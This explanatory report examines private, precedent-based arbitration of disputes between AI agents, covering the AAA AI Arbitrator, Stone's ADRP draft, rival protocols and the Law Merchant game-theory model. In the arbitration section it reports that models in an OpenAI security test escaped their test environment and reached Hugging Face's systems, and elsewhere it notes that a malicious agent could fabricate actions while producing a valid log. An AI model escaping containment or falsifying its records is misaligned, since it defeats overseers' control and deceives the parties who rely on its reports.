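# Private, precedent-based dispute resolution among AI agents: consistency and capture

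## Disputes between AI agents and the private bodies that offer to settle them

AI agents are software systems that act for a person or a firm, for example by comparing suppliers, agreeing prices, placing orders and paying. When an order goes wrong, somebody has to decide who bears the loss, but a lawsuit over a small order costs more than the order is worth. Several companies and arbitration bodies have proposed private systems to decide such disputes, some of which would have AI models make the decisions. In some of these designs, earlier decisions would guide later ones. It is still unclear whether such a system would treat like cases alike, or whether it would stay independent of the firms that use it and run it.

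In *ADRP*, Stone (2026) uses a worked example to illustrate a draft technical protocol for handling disputes between agents. A small business sends an agent to book a $250 hotel room in Portland. The owner means Portland, Oregon, but the instruction leaves out the state, and the agent books a room in Portland, Maine. The two sides disagree about whether a room in Maine counts as what the business ordered. The agent's log can prove that the booking took place, when, and at what price, but it cannot settle that question. The hotel supplied the room it sold, but the business cannot use it.

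The parties to this dispute are the business and the hotel, not their agents. They are the principals, the people or firms for whom agents act and who bear the gain or loss. Stone follows American agency law on this point. An agent may flag a problem to its principal, but only the principal, or a delegate the principal has authorised, may file a claim. Different companies, the operators, may run the marketplace where the booking took place, the arbitration service, and the AI model behind the agent or the arbitrator. None of these companies stands to lose the $250, but each may care a good deal about the rule the case sets, because the same question will arise in other bookings.

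### Arbitration and precedent

In arbitration, two parties agree that a neutral third party, the arbitrator, will decide their dispute privately and that they will accept the ruling, which lawyers call an award. They usually agree to this in a contract signed long before any dispute arises, and the ruling binds them because courts back that agreement. In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 lets the winner seek a court judgment if the loser refuses to pay. Courts may overturn a ruling only on narrow grounds, such as bias or misconduct, and they generally cannot examine the arbitrator's reasoning, as the law professor David Horton explains in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). A ruling can therefore contradict one made a month earlier on the same question and still bind the loser. Appeal courts keep trial judges'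 decisions roughly consistent, but arbitration has no appeal process unless the forum, the body that hears the dispute, creates one.

Arbitration also covers only disputes that the parties have agreed to arbitrate. OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal security test had escaped the test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The arbitration provider JAMS later published *AI-on-AI Incidents*. *AI-on-AI Incidents* argues for mediation, in which a neutral person helps the two sides find their own settlement, when one firm's AI harms another firm's systems. The firms may have no contract with each other, and so no agreement to arbitrate. The Portland case is easier because the two sides had a deal.

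Precedent requires an arbitrator, who could otherwise decide each case afresh, to follow an earlier ruling on a similar case or explain why not. Suppose the arbitrator in the Portland case holds that a buyer who leaves out the state bears part of the loss. If another agent later books a room in the wrong Springfield, the new arbitrator must apply the Portland ruling or identify a relevant difference, perhaps that this buyer had already given the hotel the address of a meeting in the right city.

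Drafters write a rule before the cases arrive, in general words such as "an order must name the city and the state," and it applies to everything those words cover. A precedent starts from the facts of one case, and its scope is not fully clear until later arbitrators decide which other cases resemble it. Precedent therefore suits problems no drafter foresaw, but it also lets anyone who can choose which cases to fight and which to settle help shape the rules.

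People who write about agent commerce often mention reputation scores alongside rulings. A score sums up how a party has behaved and may help buyers avoid a careless hotel, but it does not determine who owes what for a room in Maine. Stone keeps reputation and precedent separate, and in the first version of the protocol, the system would log reputation without acting on it.

### Testing for consistency

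Consistency means that like cases get like rulings. The phrase covers three properties, and a system can have one of them without the others.

A language model can give different answers to the same input, so the simplest test of an AI arbitrator's consistency is to submit one case file many times and count the outcomes. Suppose the arbitrator orders a refund in 80 runs out of 100 and refuses one in the other 20. The chance that two separate runs agree is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68, so roughly one in three pairs of identical disputes would end differently.

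*Like cases before different arbitrators.* If a pool has two AI arbitrators, and one always refunds the buyer in a Portland case while the other never does, both pass the repeat test, but a buyer's result depends entirely on which one gets the case. In Stone's design, a verifiable random draw makes that choice. Giving matched cases to every arbitrator in the pool and comparing the rulings tests for this inconsistency.

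Identical disputes heard in March and October may be decided by different models using different precedents, because operators update their software and the store of past rulings grows. Some change is healthy, since an arbitrator ought to be able to abandon a bad rule. A fair test of consistency would therefore count unexplained changes separately from those the arbitrator announced and gave reasons for.

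It is hard to say which cases are alike. Two copies of the same case file are, but a hotel booking and a freight delivery that both went to the wrong Portland may or may not be. An arbitrator who wants to avoid following a precedent can nearly always find some difference between the cases. Any test of consistency that uses separate cases therefore has to specify beforehand which facts matter. Otherwise, the tester can excuse every pair of conflicting rulings afterwards.

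Consistency is also no guarantee of fairness. An arbitrator who rules for the hotel every time scores full marks.

### Testing for capture

Capture means that a forum's rules or rulings come to serve a party or operator that has influence over the forum. It can involve bribery, but it can also happen without a bribe or any intent. The evidence that would show capture depends on who gains from it.

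To test for favouritism toward a party, one can keep the facts of the Portland case, replace a small inn with a large hotel chain, and see whether the ruling changes. This catches favouritism in single rulings but not bias in the rules themselves. A rule that buyers bear the loss from vague instructions applies to everyone, so a name swap would find nothing, yet the rule favours a chain that sells many rooms and seldom buys one. To find capture in the rules, one has to trace how they arose: which cases the chain fought, which it quietly settled, and whether rulings shifted after it gained a say over fees or the choice of arbitrators. Win rates alone are weak evidence, because a chain that refunds every customer with a good complaint and contests only the bad ones will win most of its cases even before an honest arbitrator.

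The forum's operator has its own interests because it needs parties to keep sending it cases. It may also control the list of arbitrators. In Stone's protocol, SwarmSync, the company where Stone works, would publish that list. Stone concedes that one operator might come to dominate the pool, and that random selection reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. An independent panel could review a sample of the forum's old cases to check whether, where the panel disagrees with the forum, the forum's decisions tend to favor the parties that bring it business.

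The model's supplier is the least visible of the three, because it appears nowhere in the case. The Verge reported in *All rise for JudgeGPT* (January 2026) that the American Arbitration Association built its AI Arbitrator on OpenAI's models, so both the association and OpenAI need to be independent of the parties. If the agent that booked the wrong Portland also ran on an OpenAI model, a ruling that blamed the agent's reasoning rather than the owner's wording would fault a product of the arbitrator's own supplier. Nobody has shown that this sways a ruling. A researcher could test it by giving the same case file to models from several suppliers and varying which supplier's model the agent at fault ran on.

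### What is in use

The American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit body founded in 1926, runs the closest thing to such a system that is open to users. It launched the AI Arbitrator on 3 November 2025, according to its announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes it as the first tool from a major arbitration institution to generate awards. At launch, the AI Arbitrator took two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents, without hearing witnesses. The association has since opened it to commercial cases of the same kind, according to its product page, *AI Arbitrator*.

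The parties upload their arguments and evidence. The software summarises them, and each side confirms or corrects the summary of its own case. The software then analyses the main issues and drafts an award with brief reasons. A human arbitrator, whom the software picks from the association's roster, may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it. These steps come from the version of the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* that took effect on 18 February 2026.

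How much the human arbitrator decides is less clear. Under the rules, the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, but the association says on its product page that the AI makes no case decisions on its own. These can both be true if the arbitrator corrects the drafts that are wrong, but the parties can't easily check this because they see the final award and never the draft. The arbitrator's signature also matters legally. Amy Schmitz, a law professor whom Bloomberg Government interviewed, considers it questionable whether American courts would enforce an award that no human had signed off on.

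The AI Arbitrator has been used little, at least in the months for which figures exist. In *The surprising case for AI judges*, a February 2026 interview with The Verge's Decoder podcast, Bridget McCormack, then the association's president, said there was one case in the system. As of March it had not issued an award, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), partly because both sides have to agree to use it. Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, found many lawyers reluctant to go first. Parties filed 580,000 cases of all kinds with the association in 2025, according to its home page, *The World’s Leading Provider of Dispute Solutions*. The product page gives no case count for the AI Arbitrator. It advertises results 20–25% faster and savings of at least 35%, but these figures cannot be measurements of finished cases.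 The law firm Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) gave the same figures in early February, before any case had finished, and traced them to trials.

The AI Arbitrator also does not use precedent in the sense meant here. Akin Gump reports that the association trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, but the rules do not require anyone to cite an earlier award or explain a departure from it. The association keeps awards confidential, so a party cannot read the ones that influenced the draft or argue that its own case is different. The training may well produce consistent rulings, but that consistency would come from learned patterns that outsiders could not inspect.

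The service is also a poor fit for the Portland case. Filing a claim costs $2,500, ten times the price of the room, and Akin Gump estimated that an award would take 30 to 45 days. Two firms could in principle use the service for a dispute over a larger contract made by their agents, if both consented.

### What exists on paper

The schemes that address agents' disputes directly are drafts and proposals. Stone's protocol is an Internet-Draft, a working document that an individual can post with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises much of how the internet works. Posting a draft implies no endorsement, and the Task Force's tracker lists Stone's, last revised on 4 September 2026, as an individual document outside its publication streams. The protocol requires a 90-day trial run before general release. *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025), a draft with an expiry date of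 17 April 2026, sets out message formats and standards of evidence for agents that file disputes themselves. *Autonomous Economic Agent Protocol* (Duris, 2026), also a draft, includes automated dispute resolution in a wider scheme that also covers identity, reputation and liability.

The American Arbitration Association has written about agents' disputes but does not yet offer a service designed for them. Its April 2026 article, *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce*, summarises a paper by McCormack and David Fischer, who heads the company Integra Ledger. They pose four questions about any such dispute: who is ultimately behind an action, on whose behalf they are acting, what the parties agreed, and what authority the agent had. The Portland case depends on the third question, and the other three are easy to answer. In a longer chain, where one agent hires another that hires a third, finding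 the principal could take up most of the case.

No system is publicly known to apply precedent to disputes between agents at scale. The one service in use keeps its rulings private, and the protocol that would require arbitrators to cite earlier rulings has not finished its trial. Evidence on how precedent would work among agents therefore has to come from theory, older private courts and online marketplaces, and experiments with language models.

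### Four possible outcomes

Suppose that such systems do spread, and that arbitrators in many forums begin to rule on vague place names.

The private bodies' rulings might converge on one rule, such as that a buyer whose agent books a hotel in Portland without giving the state bears the loss. Everyone could then plan around the rule, and buyers' agents would soon learn to include the state. But the rule need not be a good one. If the hotel's booking system could easily have asked "Oregon or Maine?", a rule that put the loss on the hotel would have prevented more mistakes.

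Fragmentation is the opposite case, in which one marketplace's forum puts the loss on buyers, another's puts it on sellers, and each follows its own precedents. Each forum would pass a consistency test on its own rulings, but identical bookings would end differently in different marketplaces.

When forums differ, parties have a reason to forum shop, that is, to choose a forum because it is likely to rule in their favor. Stone proposes that each principal name a pool of arbitrators when it deploys its agent. This stops a party from picking a friendly forum after a dispute starts, but a firm that knows it will mostly be selling can still pick a pool that favors sellers. Voluntary schemes also allow forum shopping. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) released the Resolution Simulator, which gives one side a simulated decision based on the AI Arbitrator's reasoning. A party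 that dislikes the simulated decision can decline the AI Arbitrator and try another forum, unless a contract already commits it to the AI Arbitrator.

The last possible outcome is that repeat players, the parties that appear in many disputes, and operators gain an advantage. A hotel chain with a thousand similar cases can settle the ones likely to make bad precedent and fight the ones likely to make good precedent. A small business with one wrong booking wants its $250 back and has no reason to care about the next case. An operator can shape every ruling at once by setting the list of arbitrators, the fees or the model used. This advantage can arise alongside any of the other three outcomes. It is hardest to see alongside convergence, because a rule that one chain worked for years to obtain looks from outside like ordinary agreement among arbitrators.

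## How a machine ruling is made, stored and reused

A repeat player can shape the rules only if a forum keeps its rulings and later arbitrators consult them. Stone's draft, the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (ADRP), sets out a procedure for both. Its first version covers only disputes between American businesses.

ADRP is one company's proposal, and the Internet Engineering Task Force has not endorsed it. Stone submitted the first version in April 2026 as a candidate standard but labelled the September revision informational. The W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group, which does not speak for the web standards body W3C, criticised four earlier SwarmSync drafts, some of which ADRP builds on. It objected that SwarmSync had written all four alone and acted as both marketplace and verifier in the only known deployment.

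### The mandate

Before an agent starts work, its principal signs an arbitration mandate that specifies a pool of arbitrators, the governing law, the fee schedule, the size of an appeal panel, and what happens to the money if the arbitrators miss their deadline. The agent's credentials include a hash of the mandate, which is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one character gives a completely different one. A principal may replace its mandate later, but the old one still governs deals already under way, so the business in the Portland case could not change its terms after seeing the booking in Maine.

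In April, Stone described the mandate as a written agreement that made the protocol enforceable under existing law. In the September revision, Stone dropped that claim and told users to get legal advice. The April version gave the buyer an automatic refund if a deadline was missed. The September text instead recommends holding the money and appointing another panel, but a table in the same draft still lists the automatic refund. Two programmers who followed the draft could therefore build systems that treat the same missed deadline differently.

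Both sides of a deal have a mandate, and the two may conflict. *ATXN* (Stone, 2026), a companion draft that defines the transaction, requires each side's agent to carry the hash of its mandate, but neither ATXN nor ADRP has a rule for deciding whose mandate governs. In the first version of ADRP, the two sides cannot name different pools, because every mandate must point to the single list that SwarmSync publishes. Other terms can still conflict. For example, after a missed deadline, the business's mandate might require a refund to the buyer, while the hotel's might require payment to the hotel. If a second pool opens, the two sides could also disagree about who hears the case.

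### Disputes for code and disputes about meaning

The protocol divides disputes into two classes. Software settles those whose answer follows from the records: whether someone altered the agent's log, whether the agent's authority had expired, whether the timestamps are out of order, whether outside data contradicts the log, or whether the agent broke a limit that software can check, such as a spending cap. Arbitrators handle only disputes about meaning, such as whether the work was good enough, whether it suited the buyer's purpose, or whether the order was too vague to tell.

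Code settles less than this division suggests, because software can confirm that nobody changed a log afterwards but not that the log was true to begin with. The W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group quoted an admission in SwarmSync's draft on log formats that a malicious agent could invent actions and still produce a valid log.

A buyer can leave less to argue about by attaching automatic tests to an order. The Portland order had none, but a test for "OR" in the hotel's address would have caught the mistake when the booking came back. Software settles the dispute if every test passes, and arbitrators settle it if the order has no tests. Because few people write such tests by hand, Stone requires any working system to include a tool that turns plain English into tests, but leaves the tool's design open. Whoever builds that tool will influence which disputes reach an arbitrator.

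### Filing, draw, ruling and payment

The agent that booked the wrong room may flag the problem, and the business then has 72 hours to file a claim. For deals up to $1,000, the filing fee is 10% of the deal's value, with a range of $1 to $100. AI panels hear these disputes, while human arbitrators hear larger ones for a fee of $50 to $1,000.

A verifiable random function then picks the arbitrators. It uses a secret key to turn the hash of the filing into a number that others can't predict but can check afterwards. Stone does not specify who holds the key. The holder could try different wordings of a claim until one drew a friendly panel.

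An AI panel has four hours to rule. It can pay the seller, refund the buyer or split the money. The ruling record contains the verdict, any split, the signing arbitrator's identity and credentials, the time, and a hash of the reasons. One arbitrator signs, and the record has no place for votes or dissents, so a later reader cannot tell a unanimous ruling from a close one.

An outside payment company holds the money in escrow until the ruling. Anyone can then run a short program that checks the signatures and credentials and produces the payment instruction. Two honest users of the program must always get the same instruction. This makes the step from ruling to payment consistent, but two panels could still rule differently on the same facts.

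Either side may appeal a small case within 12 hours, for one and a half times the original fee. Five arbitrators from a different part of the pool hear the appeal. Four of them must agree, and their ruling is final.

### The hotel case in numbers

In Stone's example, the business files a claim over the $250 booking and pays a $25 fee. The panel finds that the agent's choice was reasonable but that the owner meant Oregon. It returns 70% of the money ($175) to the business and lets the hotel keep 30% ($75) because the business's order was vague. The business also loses half its filing fee, or $12.50.

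| Outcome | Business | Hotel |
|---|---|---|
| No claim filed | −$250.00 | +$250.00 |
| Claim rejected as frivolous | −$275.00 | +$250.00 |
| Stone's 70/30 split | −$87.50 | +$75.00 |
| Full refund, fee returned | $0.00 | $0.00 |

The example pays the full $250 to the two parties, which leaves nothing for the arbitrators. Stone sets their pay at 2% of the deal's value, here $5, and takes it from the losing side's share of the escrow. The draft does not define which side has lost when a panel splits the money.

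The same gap affects the filing fee. The fee schedule covers a filer who wins and a filer who loses, but not one who wins 70%. Stone's example treats the business as a loser that brought new evidence. Another panel could reasonably count a 70% refund as a win and return the whole $25. The draft also allows forfeited fees to fund the arbitrator pool, which gives arbitrators a small financial interest in treating filers as losers.

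An appeal would cost $37.50. The business could gain at most another $75, so if losing means forfeiting the whole fee, an appeal makes sense only if the chance of a full refund is better than one in three. The hotel could win back $175, and needs only about an 18% chance of complete victory. (Both figures ignore the risk of a worse result on appeal.)

### What the precedent rule requires

Every signed ruling goes into the precedent store, which indexes it by the contract template's hash, the type of claim, the verdict, the arbitrator's identity and the time of signing. Later arbitrators must search for rulings on similar templates and "either CITE or DISTINGUISH them" in their reasons. Distinguishing a ruling means explaining why it does not fit the new case.

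The rule requires arbitrators to find *similar* templates, but the index uses hashes, which match only identical ones. Stone leaves similarity search to a later version of the protocol. The draft also doesn't define a template. If the hash covers the completed order, including dates and guests' names, almost no two orders will match. If it covers only the blank form, every dispute over an order placed on that form will match, whatever the dispute is about.

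Searching by claim type narrows the results but can miss relevant rulings. In Stone's example, the business files under "quality mismatch," but the panel decides that the real problem is an ambiguous order. Because the draft indexes rulings by claim type rather than by what the panel found, an arbitrator searching for rulings on ambiguous orders could miss this one.

Even an arbitrator who finds the Portland ruling may not be able to read it. The record contains only a hash of the reasons. Someone who already has the text can use the hash to check that it is genuine, but nobody can recover the text from the hash. Stone neither requires anyone to publish the reasons nor specifies where to keep them. Every software kit for the protocol must offer six functions, but none of them searches the store or retrieves reasons.

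No automatic check enforces the duty to cite, either. The program that checks a ruling before payment does not read the reasons, and the kit's function for issuing rulings leaves them blank by default. An arbitrator could ignore every earlier ruling, give no reasons, and still produce a valid record that moves the money. A party could appeal, but the draft does not specify how the appeal panel should treat a missing citation.

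An arbitrator may be able to obey Stone's rule without following a precedent, because the draft leaves unclear whether citing a ruling means applying it. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) is clearer. It proposes a method in which a human or AI decision-maker sorts the cases that a search returns into those that apply, which lawyers call adopted, and those that do not. The decision-maker is then supposed to base the judgment on this sorting. Under Stone's rule, an arbitrator could reach a verdict first and then look for a ruling to support it.

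Under the draft, the latest valid ruling on a transaction controls the payment, so an appeal ruling replaces the original in that case. But the draft does not rank conflicting precedents for later cases. It has no rule that appeal rulings outweigh first rulings, that new rulings outweigh old ones, or that five similar rulings outweigh one. The store also keeps overturned rulings forever, and the index has no field that marks them as overturned. An arbitrator could discover a reversal by looking for a later ruling on the same booking, but the draft does not require that check.

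### Changing one fact

Suppose a second business uses the same order form to book a room in Portland, also leaves out the state, and gets one in Maine. This time, the order includes a note that the guest is attending an event at the Oregon Convention Center. Does the first ruling bind the new panel?

If the hash covers the blank form, the search will find the ruling. If the panel also somehow has the reasons, it could distinguish the first case because this order made the city clear, and refund all $250. It could also cite the first case because the buyer again failed to name the state, and award $175. Both rulings would satisfy the draft. The precedent obliges the panel to mention the earlier case, but the $75 difference depends on how the panel reads it. The full refund seems better, since the first business lost 30% for being vague and the second business wasn't vague. It would take experiments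 to find out whether AI arbitrators would reliably see that.

A dispute with the same facts as the original case could arise on a second marketplace. That marketplace's form has a different layout, so its hash is different and an exact search finds nothing. The panel can then start afresh, even though the two disputes are identical in every way that matters.

The index therefore registers irrelevant differences while missing a relevant one. It also gives an advantage to whoever writes the forms. A marketplace that disliked a series of rulings could change a comma in its order form, and exact searches on the new form would no longer return those rulings. Similarity search might fix this, but the operator that set the similarity threshold would influence which precedents arbitrators saw.

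### Two other designs

Kotecha's Agentic Dispute Protocol, a draft from October 2025, has nearly the opposite strengths. In its sample award, two AI arbitrators and one human award $5,000 in a dispute over an online service that responded too slowly. The award includes the full findings and legal reasoning in both machine-readable and human-readable form. Two labels mark it as public and as "persuasive," the legal term for a ruling that a later judge may consider but need not follow.

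However, Kotecha's procedure does not require a later panel to look for the award, and services publish only the awards designated as public. A panel with a new Portland case could read why the first business bore 30% of the loss and then ignore it. Stone's draft imposes a duty to deal with earlier rulings but does not ensure that anyone can read them. A system of precedent needs both access to earlier rulings and a duty to deal with them.

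Kotecha also lets each service decide how to choose arbitrators, and services may consider the parties' preferences. As a partial check, Kotecha encourages services to publish bias audits of each arbitrator, including data on whether an AI arbitrator's rulings vary with the size of the organisations in the dispute. The audit scores in the draft are only illustrations.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a Precedent Registry as one of more than sixty institutions that AI agents would run on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant can rewrite. The registry would store disputes, rulings and reasoning in searchable form. A separate institution would look for arbitrators who apply precedent inconsistently across similar cases. Ruan's institutions exist only as a design. Stone suggests auditing a sample of rulings to catch collusion, but does not assign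 anyone to compare new rulings with old ones.

Ruan illustrates the registry with an invented case. An agent working for a financial firm, GSC, holds back a €340,000 payment to a Brazilian commodity trader because of a damaging news report from March 2023. The trader's lawyer objects that the trader has since fixed the problem. A panel of three people finds that the agent correctly applied GSC's rule, which covers any such report from the past 36 months. It still approves the payment because it considers the rule too strict, and it recommends changing the rule. The registry stores the ruling, which later panels "may retrieve."

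A later panel could cite this precedent either for applying the 36-month rule as written or for setting it aside when the problem has been fixed. Stored reasons would help that panel choose, but Ruan does not require it to consult them. The panel also includes a compliance officer from GSC, the firm whose decision is under challenge. An accurate, searchable registry would preserve the ruling but would not make the panel more independent.

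*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), a later paper, addresses that conflict of interest but relies less on rulings. In the system it describes, agents vote on rules that become code on a blockchain, and people sit on an Override Panel of at least five members. Nobody linked to a participating agent may sit on the panel, which would exclude GSC's officer. The panel can freeze operations, impose sanctions and amend the system's basic rules. Its powers do not include deciding what a vague order meant, so the Portland case would need a rule that agents had adopted before the booking. Ruan and Zhang plan experiments with 50 to 1,000 agents and simulated human judges to study productivity and cooperation. The experiments are not designed to measure whether similar disputes get similar rulings.

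### The draft's own open questions

Stone lists seven questions for the 90-day trial. They include whether principals will write enough tests, whether software can settle at least 60% of disputes, whether frivolous claims will stay below 2%, whether anyone will challenge the arbitration mandate in court, and whether precedents will accumulate fast enough to be useful. None of the seven is about whether similar disputes receive similar rulings.

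Stone's test for the precedent store is weak. It requires the designers to reconsider their plans if arbitrators have made fewer than 100 searches by the third month. But the protocol requires arbitrators to search in every case, so 100 rulings would produce at least 100 searches even if every search came back empty. It would be more informative to count how often a search returned a relevant ruling that the arbitrator could read. None of the five conditions for general release concerns the store either, so the protocol could launch with a store that nobody can use.

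By a rough estimate, the store could hold few rulings for each order form. Stone would adjust the fees if principals disputed more than 5% of deals or fewer than 0.05%. If a marketplace handled 100,000 deals during the trial and the dispute rate fell between those limits, principals would file between 50 and 5,000 claims. If software settled 60% of them, arbitrators would issue between 20 and 2,000 rulings. Spread evenly over 200 order forms, that is between one ruling for every ten forms and ten rulings for each form.

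The share of disputes that software would settle is a guess. Stone developed the protocol from a brainstorming session among AI agents, and the draft records their dissents. One agent, EpistemicAuditor, gave a 25% chance that typical orders would contain enough tests to settle more than half of the disputes about meaning automatically. If software settles half or fewer, the system will cost more to run, but arbitrators will issue more rulings, so the store will fill faster.

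Popular forms would collect precedents within weeks, while rare ones might go years without any. Because marketplaces and large sellers write the popular forms, the first precedents would develop around their wording.

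## How private judges can make losers pay without a state

A forum's rulings, and any precedents built on them, matter only if losers pay. A court can seize a loser's property, but that costs too much for small deals, so Stone's draft relies on money held in escrow. Medieval merchants often traded on promises of later delivery or payment, which left no money to hold in escrow. A judge at a fair also had no power over a trader who had gone home.

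In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990), Milgrom, North and Weingast built a mathematical model of how a private judge could get losers to pay without a state. They based it loosely on the Law Merchant, the commercial rules that merchants' own judges applied, and on the Champagne fairs of the 12th and 13th centuries. Whether the real fairs worked this way is a separate historical question.

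### Why strangers cheat

In the model, two traders meet, and each trades honestly or cheats. If both are honest, each earns 1. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner loses β. If both cheat, neither earns anything. For example, if a seller makes $25 on an honest sale and $50 by sending something inferior, then α is 2.

A trader earns more by cheating, whatever the partner does. Against an honest partner, a cheat earns α instead of 1, and against another cheat, earns 0 instead of losing β. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so two traders who meet only once will both cheat and earn nothing, although each would have earned 1 if both had traded honestly.

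Honest trade can survive if traders will trade again, even with different partners, and their future partners know how they have behaved. Milgrom and colleagues prove that if everyone's history is known, honesty can last if δ is at least the larger of β/(1+β) and (α−1)/(1+β). Here δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a trader gives to the next trade compared with the current one. It is close to 1 for a firm that trades constantly and close to 0 for one that rarely does. With α = 2 and β = 1, δ must be at least 0.5.

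Suppose instead that no two traders ever meet twice and nobody can find out what a partner did before. Nothing a trader does today can then affect how anyone treats it tomorrow, so the only stable outcome is that everyone cheats every time. Two agents that find each other through a search, trade once and never meet again are in this position unless later partners can learn how they behaved.

### Adding a judge

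In the model, a judge carries that information. Each round of trade has six steps:

1. Before trading, either trader may pay Q to ask the judge whether the partner has any unpaid judgments. Both traders learn who asked and what the judge answered.
2. They trade, honestly or not.
3. A trader who was cheated may appeal to the judge at a cost of C, but only if it paid for a query in step 1.
4. The judge, who never makes a mistake, orders the cheat to pay the victim J.
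5. The cheat decides whether to pay. Paying costs f(J), which is at least J because some value may be lost in the transfer. Refusing costs nothing at the time.
6. The judge adds any unpaid judgment to a permanent record.

Under the traders' strategy, a trader with no unpaid judgments queries the judge, trades honestly if the other side has also queried and has no unpaid judgments, appeals if cheated, and pays if the judge rules against it. If either side has an unpaid judgment or didn't query, the other refuses to deal. In the model, refusing to deal means that both sides cheat and earn nothing.

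The rule that only those who query may appeal gives each trader a reason to check its partner's record. Checking mainly benefits other traders, because it makes cheating them riskier, so without the rule each trader would prefer to leave the checking to someone else, and the system would fail. A trader who skips the query can't appeal, and its partner, knowing this, will cheat.

The judge only has to tell traders whether a potential partner has an unpaid judgment, not the partner's full trading history. A trader who cheated once and paid the judgment has a clean record. Almendares (2025), in *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, considers the original paper's key result to be that traders need adequate rather than complete information.

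### When losers pay

Milgrom and colleagues prove that this strategy is stable, meaning that no trader can gain by departing from it while others follow it, if and only if:

(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)]

This is their Theorem 3, and it contains three requirements.

Losers will pay if the left-hand inequality holds. A loser who pays bears f(J) now but can go on trading, earning 1 − Q each time. A loser who refuses never trades profitably again. Those future trades are worth (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) today, so that is the most a loser will pay. If δ is read as the chance of another trade, the loser can expect δ/(1 − δ) more trades, which is two when δ is 0.67, four when δ is 0.80 and nine when δ is 0.90.

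Cheating earns α − 1 more than honest trade, so a judgment deters it only if the cost to the cheat, f(J), is at least that much.

The requirement that f(J) be at least f(C) means that J must be at least C. Otherwise the victim would spend more on the appeal than it recovered, so nobody would appeal and the judge would never hear about the cheating.

The judgment therefore has to be large enough to deter cheats and reward victims, but small enough that losers would rather pay than leave the market. If trade is rare or cheating very profitable, no such amount exists.

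In the simplest of the paper's three sets of sample figures, α is 2, Q and C are both 0.5, δ is 0.67, and half of any transfer is lost, so f(J) is twice J. If an honest trade earns $25, the query and the appeal each cost $12.50. The loser can expect two more trades worth $12.50 each after the query, or $25 in all. Cheating earns $25 more than honesty. The judgment must therefore cost the loser exactly $25, of which the victim receives $12.50.

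The paper's table lists the judgment in this example as 1.0, or $25, but that figure must be f(J), the cost to the payer, not J. If J were $25, paying it would cost the loser $50, twice what its future trade is worth, so the loser would refuse. The listed figures in the other two examples must also be f(J). In each, J equals C, the cost of the appeal, and the listed figure is twice that.

The victim in the $25 example gains nothing by appealing, because the $12.50 it receives only covers the appeal. The system deters cheating here without compensating the victim. A buyer that wanted its money back would need a larger judgment and a loser with more future trade at stake.

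If every trader follows the strategy, nobody cheats, so nobody appeals or pays a judgment. Their only cost is Q, which they pay in every trade. The theorem shows that honest trade can last, but not that it will arise. A market where everybody cheats and nobody queries the judge can also be stable, because a single trader who starts querying gains nothing.

### A judge who wants bribes

Milgrom and colleagues also consider a dishonest judge who demands a bribe from a trader with a clean record and threatens to falsely report an unpaid judgment if the trader refuses. They assume that the victim can't warn anyone and that the judge will carry out the threat.

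Their answer is that paying once invites further demands. A trader that has paid expects the judge to take all its profits in every later round. It has no future to protect, so it cheats its current partner and ignores the resulting judgment. A trader that refuses misses one round of trade but keeps its future. If refusing is worth more, the judge collects no bribe and loses the fee for a query, so the threat doesn't pay. Theorem 4 gives the condition for this, which applies in addition to that of Theorem 3:

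α ≤ 1 + (1 − Q)(2δ − 1)/(1 − δ)

Rearranging this condition as α − Q ≤ (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) makes it easier to compare with Theorem 3. The right-hand side is again the value of future trade. The left-hand side is what a trader would earn by paying a very small bribe and then cheating. Future trade must therefore be worth at least α − Q to resist bribes, compared with α − 1 to deter ordinary cheating. The difference, 1 − Q, is the net profit from the one trade that a trader gives up by refusing.

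All three of the paper's examples pass the test in Theorem 3 and fail this one:

| α | Q | Payer's cost f(J) | Value of future trade | Largest α that resists bribes | δ needed for losers to pay | δ needed to resist bribes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.50 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.33 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

This is less damaging than it looks, because in every example the payer's cost exactly equals the value of future trade, so any extra requirement would make the example fail. Resisting bribes takes only one more expected trade in each case: three instead of two, five instead of four, and ten instead of nine. Failing the test also shows only that this way of resisting bribes would not work, not that a judge would take them.

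Bribes that both the trader and the judge want are harder to prevent. Milgrom and colleagues don't solve what they say appears to be the most difficult problem, a trader who pays the judge to hide an unpaid judgment. The trader's record would look clean, so it could cheat its next partner, ignore the new judgment too, and offer the judge part of the α − Q it would earn.

A bribe can be large compared with the judge's honest income. In the example with α = 7, the trader would have 6.67 to share with the judge, while the two traders together pay only 0.67 in query costs. A judge who thought only about that trade would gain up to ten times as much from the bribe. The risk of losing later business restrains the judge, but that risk depends on victims finding out that the record was false.

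### What changes when the traders are agents

Software makes most of the model's costs much smaller. An agent can check a record in moments and file a claim automatically, and little is lost in transferring an electronic payment. If Q fell to 0.01 and appeals and transfers cost next to nothing, the δ needed for losers to pay would fall from 0.67 to 0.50 in the first example, from 0.80 to 0.67 in the second and from 0.90 to 0.86 in the third. Nearly all of the fall comes from cheaper queries. Cheaper appeals alone would not lower the threshold, because the judgment must still outweigh the gain from cheating.

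However, cheap queries leave the judge with less honest income to lose. With Q at 0.01 and α at 7, a trader hiding an unpaid judgment could offer the judge a share of 6.99, about 350 times what both traders pay for their queries.
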